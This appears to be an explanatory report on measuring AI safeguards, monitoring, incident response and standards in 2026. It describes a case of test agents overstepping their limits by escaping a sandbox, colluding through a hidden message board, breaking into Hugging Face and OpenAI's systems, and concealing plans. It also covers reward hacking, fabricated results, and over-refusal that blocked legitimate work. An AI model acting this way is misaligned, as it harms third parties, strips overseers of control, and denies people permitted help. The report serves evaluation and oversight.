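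Neither measure counts how often honest users are wrongly refused. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would use it. Wrongful refusals can also far outnumber the harmful requests stopped. For example, a filter might receive a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If it catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it stops 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Wrongful refusals are easier to avoid for subjects with few legitimate uses. Larch is a hard case because a security firm testing a client's network asks for much the same help as a criminal hacker would.

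Refusal rates can also mislead because a user may reach a harmful answer gradually. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves in real situations. Anthropic called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

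### Why two developers' figures can't be compared

Larch's developer reports an attack success rate of 2% and a rival reports 18% for its own model, but the two models could be equally well protected. The rival's testers made ten attempts at each goal and counted a success if any of them worked, whereas Larch's testers made one. If every attempt on Larch has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

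Published research contains the same mistake. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The study drew 392 responses per request for the first method but only one for the second. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, also put harmful requests to an older Meta model 50 times each, with no special technique. At least one attempt worked for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialised methods in another study scored 88% on that model, but the two studies judged success differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

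The choice of test requests also affects how safe a model appears. One study's list of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of the list's ten prompts about politics would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A model that sensibly answers harmless questions looks unsafe when tested on such a list.

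After running the attacks, testers have to decide whether each one succeeded, and they often use another AI model as the judge. Suppose exactly half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it correctly identifies 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46%. On the second, it correctly identifies 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures, so the reported rate is 60%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. A similar problem appeared in one study, where judges often mistook a particular safe response from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that error with other models.

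Attackers' skill and the rules they work under also vary. According to Business Standard, companies do much of the testing internally, each with its own evaluation framework. UK AISI's times are easier to compare because one organisation tests different companies' systems and counts an attack as successful by the same standard, which is that the answers must be about as accurate as an unprotected model's. But the published report does not name the systems, and the institute says it does not intend to compare individual models or developers.

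### What 300 failed attacks prove

A single developer's good result also needs careful reading. Say that testers make 300 independent attempts to get harmful help from Larch, and every one fails. If the safeguards' true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This bound is informative, but it still allows for about 1,000 successes in 100,000 attempts.

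Detecting rare failures requires far larger tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research laboratory, applies this arithmetic to eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, a test of 520 prompts would still find no failures 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that tests of the present size are adequate for common kinds of harm but much too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

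The bound also holds only if the 300 attempts are independent, and testers often write many variants of the same prompt. If they work from 12 ideas with 25 variants each, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 prompts give about as much information as 88 independent ones. The bound then rises to roughly 3.4%.

Readers can rarely make this correction because developers leave out the necessary details. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials, and no information on how strongly the trials were related. For example, the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts produced an answer worse than a fixed refusal. The testers had drawn five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not include the number of harmful answers,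 so readers cannot work out from it how often a user would have received one.

A larger problem is that the bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. A real attacker reads the refusal, changes the approach and tries again. Because each prompt depends on the answers before it, Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 prompts. Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, the model answers almost as if it had no safeguards. Larch could pass all 300 attempts in a valid test and still fail nearly every time against one determined person who finds one.

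A failed red-team campaign can still be strong evidence that safeguards are strong if the attackers are good enough. If a red team would defeat weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, its failure is nine times as likely when the safeguards are strong (0.9 against 0.1). With Kaur's assumptions, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 requests rather than once in 1,000. But if the same team would defeat strong safeguards 85% of the time, its failure is weak evidence, because it is only one and a half times as likely when the safeguards are strong (0.15 against 0.10). To find out which kind of team they have, developers must try it on a model they already know is unsafe. Kaur finds that they often have such a model but almost never report the result.

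### When layers fail together

Multiplying the miss rates of Larch's refusal training and filter is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. In that case, if each misses 1% of harmful requests, together they miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

The combined rate is the share of harmful requests that gets past the first layer multiplied by the share of those requests that gets past the second. The filter may do much worse on requests that got past the refusal training than on harmful requests as a whole, because they are not a random sample. Suppose the refusal training lets through 1% of a million harmful requests, so that 10,000 reach the filter. If the two layers fail independently and the filter misses 1% of these, 100 get through, a combined rate of 0.01%. If the filter misses half, 5,000 get through and the combined rate is 0.5%, fifty times as high. If it misses all of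 them, 10,000 get through.

Attackers make the layers more likely to fail together, because they keep changing a request until it gets past every safeguard and then reuse what worked. Developers may also make this more likely if they build both layers from the same collection of harmful examples.

Testing each layer separately cannot reveal the problem. Multiplying the two measured rates assumes that the layers fail independently, which is what the developer most needs to test. Sending 300 requests through the whole system would not settle this, because only about three would get past the refusal training, too few to show much about how the filter handles such requests. To support the claim of 0.01% directly, the developer would need about 30,000 independent trials of both layers together without a failure, and even that would not cover an attacker who adapts.

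### Safety cases

By now Larch's developer has test scores, a red team's report, a filter's error rates and a list of vetted customers, and no formula combines them. A safety case is meant to combine them through an argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to the largest models and expects developers to be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

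*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. Larch's developer can't use this argument for break-ins, because the model got into eleven of twenty networks. It can argue instead that its controls are strong enough. Its main claim might be that a general release would not noticeably help a criminal group of modest skill to attack a hospital. Three narrower claims would support this: few such groups will get past the identity checks, those that do will rarely get past the safeguards, and staff will close these groups' accounts before they do much damage. Each claim needs evidence, and a reviewer can look for the weakest one. The 300 failed attacks support the claim about safeguards only for attackers who don't adapt, and nobody has tested the identity checks.

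OpenAI wants developers to make such arguments earlier, before a model is finished. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for "structured safety documentation" as a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity.

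The accompanying guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they advise developers to penalise models that exploit the test environment, to stop a run if the model recognises tests more often than a set limit, and to have partly trained models attack their own sandboxes. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it reached customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so OpenAI both makes the safety case and decides whether to accept it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*,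 the blogger thezvi thought the September plan far better than current practice if OpenAI carried out all of it, but was not sure it would be enough.

A more basic objection is that the evidence in a safety case has no common standard. Two developers could follow the same outline and both report that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, even if they used different requests, numbers of attempts and judges. The shared format would make their claims look comparable when they are not. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, had already criticised developers' safety policies for setting thresholds without rigorous justification and for depending on red-teaming despite its limits. A safety case that draws on the same tests has the same weaknesses, however good its argument. Kaur suggests that a case is unsound if it claims more confidence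 than its combined evidence can support. However, Kaur has not worked out how to calculate that limit and doubts whether the idea will suit real cases, which mix numbers with judgement.

The objection is a good reason not to let a safety case settle a decision yet, but a weaker reason not to write one, because untested assumptions are easier to find when they are written down. Much of the missing information would also be easy to supply. Kaur proposes a reporting form that covers, among other things, which harm the testers looked for, what they counted as one trial, how many trials and failures there were, and how many answers they drew for each prompt. Developers already have these facts when they finish a test.

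## How AI systems are monitored, and what monitoring misses

The safety case for Larch assumes that staff will notice a criminal group and close its account. This requires the developer to record what the group does, pick it out from other activity, judge it correctly and act in time. In 2026 several developers discovered that their monitoring had failed at one or more of these steps, often while they were testing their own models.

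### From an event to a report

Suppose an employee of a security firm sells access to the firm's Larch account, and the buyer asks Larch to find a way into a hospital's network. The developer's servers log the requests, Larch's answers, its written reasoning and its tool calls (the commands it sends to other programs). Software scores the session, often with the help of another AI model, and raises an alarm if the score is high enough. A member of the developer's staff then reads the session and decides whether it is an attack or the firm's ordinary work for a client. If it looks like an attack, staff end the session, suspend the account and cancel any passwords Larch obtained. The developer then informs the hospital, and perhaps the government and the public.

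Staff can't review a session that raised no alarm, and nobody can reconstruct a session that the servers didn't log. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 workshop where more than 400 participants discussed such gaps. Conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss an agent's unauthorised actions or a change in a model's behaviour. A model may also produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators can't count on reproducing an incident.

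The chain also has to be fast. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they did much of the work within 13 hours. A team that reviewed alarms once a day could have missed most of it. Developers can let software stop sessions automatically, but then every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. Japan AISI adds in its framework for responding to AI incidents that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down far more than it needs to.

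### Who holds the records

During training, the developer holds nearly all the evidence: successive versions of the model, the tasks it attempted, its reasoning and the logs of the computers it ran on. When a third-party evaluator tests the model, the evaluator has the logs of its practice networks, while the developer has the record of what its own servers received and sent.

After release, the records are more scattered. Larch's developer can see the command Larch sent to the hospital's network, but only the hospital's logs show what the command did. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security vendor Mitiga, therefore advises companies to keep those logs out of the agent's reach and treat the agent's own account as a claim rather than evidence. If a model's weights are public, the developer sees only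 what users choose to share.

Monitoring after release is also a less developed practice. NIST (2026) used three workshops and a literature review to list the gaps in this monitoring, and found repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and this text can explain an action that looks ambiguous in a network log. If Larch opens a connection to an unfamiliar computer, it may be following the customer's instructions or looking for a way round them. The reasoning may reveal which, sometimes before Larch acts. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes an agent in the Hugging Face attack that wrote "We should obey collective", which no network log would have recorded, and later tried an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

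But this text may be incomplete, and training can make it less complete. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions breaking a rule, the model may learn to keep breaking the rule without mentioning it. The text can also mislead its readers. The researchers who investigated the July attack used AI models to read the agents' records. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, found those models "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' reasoning.

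Developers therefore combine monitoring of a model's written reasoning with other safeguards. A network log, for example, records a forbidden connection regardless of what the model wrote about it. After the attack, OpenAI planned to monitor written reasoning more closely, strengthen network protections, confine programs more tightly and improve its alerts.

### Ten thousand false alarms

As with filters, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000,000 sessions with Larch are harmful, and that a detector catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 9.9 of the harmful sessions on average, along with about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

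9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. At five minutes an alarm, a reviewer would need more than 100 eight-hour days to read them all, and would probably have stopped expecting to find anything long before the end.

The developer could raise the threshold for an alarm. If that cut false alarms to 100 and the share of harmful sessions caught to 70%, about one alarm in 15 would be real, but the detector would miss three of the ten harmful sessions. The developer could instead pass the flagged sessions to a second detector of the same quality. That would leave about 100 false alarms and still catch nearly all the harmful sessions, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently, a condition that also applies to layered safeguards.

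Combining sessions from one account can help more. Suppose the million sessions come from 100,000 accounts with ten sessions each, and one account is responsible for all ten harmful sessions. If staff review only accounts with at least three flags, and the detector's errors are independent, they would review about 11 honest accounts and almost certainly the harmful one. This approach fails for Larch's best customers, since a security firm does suspicious-looking work every day and would trigger the detector repeatedly. An attacker who knew the rule could also avoid reaching three flags by spreading the sessions over ten accounts.

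### What happened in July, and who noticed

OpenAI's agents had shown warning signs for weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model on cybersecurity tasks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Sabin (*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026) and Metz and Stone reconstruct the early signs from OpenAI's technical report. The later dates come mainly from *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters article by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai that relies partly on unnamed sources. OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them.

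| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents under test reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed, and the evaluation continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face contained the attack; the FBI heard of it before OpenAI noticed |
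| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it | OpenAI realised only after this that the agents were its own |
| About 20 July | The two companies first spoke about the attack | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

In May and June, monitoring detected the signals, but the people who saw them judged them unimportant. OpenAI concluded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. A better detector would have made little difference unless staff also had clear criteria for stopping a test.

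OpenAI also ran the test without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity in its commercial products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI believes those systems would have identified the attack as unsafe, but this is its own assessment, made after the attack. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face was over, the agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

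Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack on it, because a safeguard against misuse got in the way. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) reports that two Anthropic models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, who published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the summary in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack. The three investigators could not read all of this in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that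 they would have detected one. OpenAI set the terms, limited the inquiry to the week of the attack and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. The investigation is the most detailed account of how the agents cooperated, but it can't establish what happened in May and June.

METR has since asked developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models and examine the training data. This access would help them determine whether training taught the behaviour, which they cannot do from logs alone. OpenAI found that in one training run some models had received rewards after using unintended methods.

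### When the test does the harm

Anthropic then reviewed its records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which Claude models had reached the internet and got into the production systems of three organisations, according to The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). With the 1% error rate in the Larch example, a monitor checking that many runs would raise about 1,400 false alarms, compared with three real cases. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

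Google and Meta also reported escapes that year. A model had once tried to enter the evaluation systems of UK AISI, a government tester, which later reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. That rate is thousands of times higher than Anthropic's, but Anthropic's figure covers only break-ins at outside organisations, so the two rates can't be used to judge whose models are safer.

Testers used to worry mainly that a poor test would give a false answer. These cases show that the most informative tests of dangerous abilities are now risky to run, because they combine a capable model, strong tools and reduced safeguards. Better elicitation increases the risk, because it leaves the developer with more to contain if isolation fails.

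If institutes in ten countries adopt the same hacking test, they also need to agree on how to confine the model, who checks the internet connection, who watches the run and when to stop it. A shared checklist could catch misunderstandings like the one between Anthropic and its partner, in which each side may assume that the other has made the check.

### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US centre published voluntary practices for such incidents with the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for civilian cyber defence. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

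The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, and they define the scope of the task or keep humans in charge. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside, so the agents' internet access in May would probably qualify. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If Larch's testers found an open internet connection before any agent had used it, that could be a near-miss.

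"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies do not count that as a control incident. The definition distinguishes between agents that depart from their task and agents that someone has hijacked. The Mitiga executive considers this a blind spot, because the affected company has suffered an intrusion in both cases.

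The ten practices fall into five phases. To prepare, operators give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list and build a way to stop them quickly (practice 1). They should assume that agents will often find and exploit security flaws. They also set criteria and severity scores for incidents, run drills, open a channel for outsiders to report problems, and bring in independent auditors (practice 2). Senior leaders should allow a run to start or resume only if they find the risk acceptable. Clear criteria might have changed the decision of 27 June, and a reporting channel might have shortened the week Hugging Face spent dealing with an attacker it couldn't identify.

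Detection starts with monitoring the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the host computer and the network (practice 3). Operators can also plant canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something it should never reach. Canaries largely avoid the base-rate problem because honest work almost never sets them off. The monitors also need protection and testing, and operators should treat a model's output as a possible attack on the monitors (practice 4). The National Law Review's analysis of the later practices is similarly cautious about AI reviewers, recommending that humans verify the key facts and that models from another family cross-check the reviewers' analysis.

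That caution goes against the industry's habits. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test because of the volume of data. People can't realistically review everything, but they can check a sample, the most serious alarms and the facts on which a decision depends.

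In the response phase, operators preserve the evidence, including model weights and rejected tool calls (practice 5). They shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke the credentials the agents used (practice 6). The shutdown policy should also cover a monitor that fails or shows signs of tampering. To recover, operators verify containment before restarting, for instance by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it (practice 7). If the incident happened during training, the repair must neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect, as penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals could do.

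The last phase is reporting. Operators inform everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those who were not the final target (practice 8). They meet their legal duties to notify government and then, if they choose, send details of control incidents and near-misses to the US centre and the NSA (practice 9). They also share information with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate (practice 10), according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

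The document creates no legal duties, but existing ones still apply, such as the duty to report certain cybersecurity incidents to CISA. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct anyway, through contracts, insurers' questionnaires and lawsuits. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

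### Which reports countries could pool

The European Union and some US states already have binding rules on reporting AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect. These laws differ more in what triggers a report than in their deadlines.

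| | US practices of October 2026 | EU AI Act | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls | An incident or malfunction that leads to serious harm to health, property or the environment, among other listed outcomes | Among others, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some deception of the developer by its model |
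| Harm necessary? | No | Yes | For most categories |
| Near-misses | Defined separately | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding | Binding |

The attack on Hugging Face easily fits the first column, but whether it meets the EU or California definitions is debatable. It injured nobody, so under the EU definition the question would be whether stolen code and credentials amount to serious harm to property. California's category of deception might apply to agents that tried to keep their plans secret, but it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it and requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk.

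A reporting system built around released products will also miss many incidents in testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI holds mainly responsible, because it was for internal use only and the AI Act mostly regulates models that developers place on the market. Representative Suhas Subramanyam said after the attack that reporting was still voluntary. He overlooked the state laws, but his statement was close to the truth for an incident of this kind.

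Before members of the Network could combine their reports to find out whether control incidents are becoming more common, they would need to agree on whether the AI system is the source of an incident or its target. SecurityWeek reported that a CISA exercise on AI incidents focused on threats to the AI system and connected systems, which is nearly the reverse of the October definition. Members would also have to agree on how much harm an incident must involve, whether hijacked agents count, and whether to include models that nobody outside the company can use. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control by a failure of human oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition would exclude many events that the October practices include.

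The unit of counting matters just as much. The July attack is one incident, or about 700 if a country counts each agent that took part. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, and estimates the true number at more than 80. METR had documented 44 cases in a report published in May, including some in which agents fabricated results. These totals use different definitions and cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other. They also can't be converted into rates without the number of test runs. A company that monitors its systems more closely will report more incidents, so a rising total could mean worse behaviour or better monitoring.

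Finally, countries would have to count reporting deadlines from the same event. For the July attack, that could be the first break-in, Hugging Face's discovery or the day OpenAI recognised its own agents. Evidence is also lost when notice comes late. The Mitiga executive says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. A victim that keeps logs for 90 days, as many do, would then have six days to save the logs from the start of that period.

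Countries may take years to agree on a full legal definition of an incident, but they could agree much sooner on which facts a report should contain. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal notification of an authority from the ongoing sharing of safety knowledge between companies, researchers and governments. This sharing could use a common form with fields for the type of model, the safeguards, the actions taken, the harm done and the dates of each step. Each country could then apply its own legal threshold to the same record.

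According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

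## How a shared practice becomes a standard, and what exists for AI

A common incident form would at first be only a shared practice, which any country could drop. Few AI documents have moved from shared practice to a standard that a law or contract refers to. Those that have mostly cover how a company organises its work. They do not specify how to test a frontier model or how dangerous one is allowed to be.

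### From a chemistry test to a law

A test's protocol is the full set of procedures for running it. For a written test of whether a model gives dangerous help in chemistry, the protocol covers which questions the model gets, how testers word the prompts, which tools and settings the model has, how many answers testers collect and how they mark them.

At first, the people who build the test decide all of this. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one example, DualChem, which the data company Scale AI released in October 2026. It was the first test from Scale's partnership with the US centre, announced 20 months earlier. DualChem has 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half of the questions correctly.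 The best model got about 67% right. Even when models recognised that a question could have a dangerous use, they usually answered it. Scale withholds the questions so that models can't learn them in training, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to look for faulty questions, as OpenAI's engineers did with SWE-bench.

The protocol becomes a shared practice when other testers copy it. Nobody votes on this, and it can take months or never happen. Governments sometimes write such practices down together, as in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

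A single agency can also turn the practice into a guideline. On 30 January 2026, the US centre published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guideline for automated tests like this one. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Anyone could comment for 60 days, and the centre asked which of the draft's practices were established and which were only emerging. NIST decides what the final text contains. The Network's guidance still cited the draft in July, so the draft stage had lasted at least five months.

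National delegations have to agree on a consensus standard. ISO and the IEC, the two international organisations behind ISO/IEC 42001, run a joint committee on AI in which each participating country has one vote. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would set common approaches to benchmarks and red-teaming for generative AI. The proposal stage ended on 10 June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, and ISO now lists the project as approved, with a draft from a working group. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended the joint committee's meeting in April 2026.

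ISO standards usually take about three years, which would put publication of ISO/IEC 42119-8 around the middle of 2028. It may come sooner because it is a technical specification, a provisional form ISO uses for fields that are still changing. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, is also contributing to the text, and two related standards already cite its benchmarks as examples.

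NIST is trying to shorten this stage. In its Zero Drafts pilot, announced in March 2025, NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, collects comments, and submits a well-advanced draft to a standards body. The first draft, on public documentation of AI, came out in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 16 September. A second document, on testing, began with an outline, and NIST plans to send the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC group. This faster route took 16 months to produce a first public draft, and the formal process had not yet started.

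The last stage is a reference in law. In the European Union, the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write a standard, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts it. The Commission then checks the text against the law. If it approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. This "presumption of conformity" spares the company from having to persuade them that its own method is good enough.

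Only one AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has come through this process so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August. EN 18286 went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and the reference in the Official Journal to 14 October, about 41 months after the Commission's request.

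It would have taken longer under the normal rules, but CEN and CENELEC allowed a draft to skip the final vote if the enquiry went well (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* had given the end of January 2027 as the publication date. The delays also changed the law, because missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

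A chemistry protocol for frontier models could not take this route today, because by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. A contract could be quicker, since the buyer sets the terms and they apply as soon as both sides sign. The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, has drafted a clause that would let the government evaluate the AI systems it purchases, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. But the draft allows tests of bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", so a seller could not tell from the clause which protocol the government would use.

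### Terms, methods, processes and thresholds

A standard can define a term, a measurement method, a management process or a threshold. For Larch, the term could be "breaking into a network", the method would cover how testers run the practice networks, the process would set who reviews the result before release, and the threshold would be that Larch may break into no more than half of the practice networks. People can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others.

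AI terminology is only partly standardised. ISO and the IEC published a general vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022, but terms for newer concepts are still unsettled. For instance, the Network uses "capability elicitation" for what NIST AI 800-2 calls "performance optimisation", although the United States belongs to the Network. In March 2026 NIST described the common terminology for monitoring AI after deployment as nascent. The October definition of a control incident is an attempt to fill one such gap, but it is an American guideline that other countries need not adopt.

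Several methods are in draft. Besides AI 800-2, NIST has published AI 800-3, which proposes a statistical model for estimating the uncertainty of test scores. NIST tried it on 22 frontier models and three tests, and in many cases it gave more precise estimates than current techniques. Another draft, AI 200-2, is a framework for evaluating AI systems in different fields of use. NIST invited comments on it until 6 October in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). NIST has also begun running some tests itself. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service in which researchers submit unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST scores every model with the same metrics. The service began with models that process images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

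In Europe, developers of the largest models can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments, to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission has endorsed the code, but a developer that follows it gets no presumption of conformity, because only a harmonised standard can provide that. The Network points out that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a score reflects what the testers meant to measure rather than, say, a leaked answer or a broken tool. A result is reproducible if others who repeat the test get much the same result. Many different methods could meet these criteria. Both tests of Larch might satisfy Appendix 3 without making the eleven networks any easier to compare with the seven.

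Standards for management processes are the most settled. In 2023, NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, and ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify companies against it. ISO/IEC 23894 only gives guidance on managing AI risk. EN 18286 also covers processes, giving providers of high-risk systems a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). JTC 21 is also working on a risk management standard, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is the enquiry draft of May 2026. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. Those the site highlights cover subjects such as data governance, environmental sustainability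 and the skills of AI ethicists.

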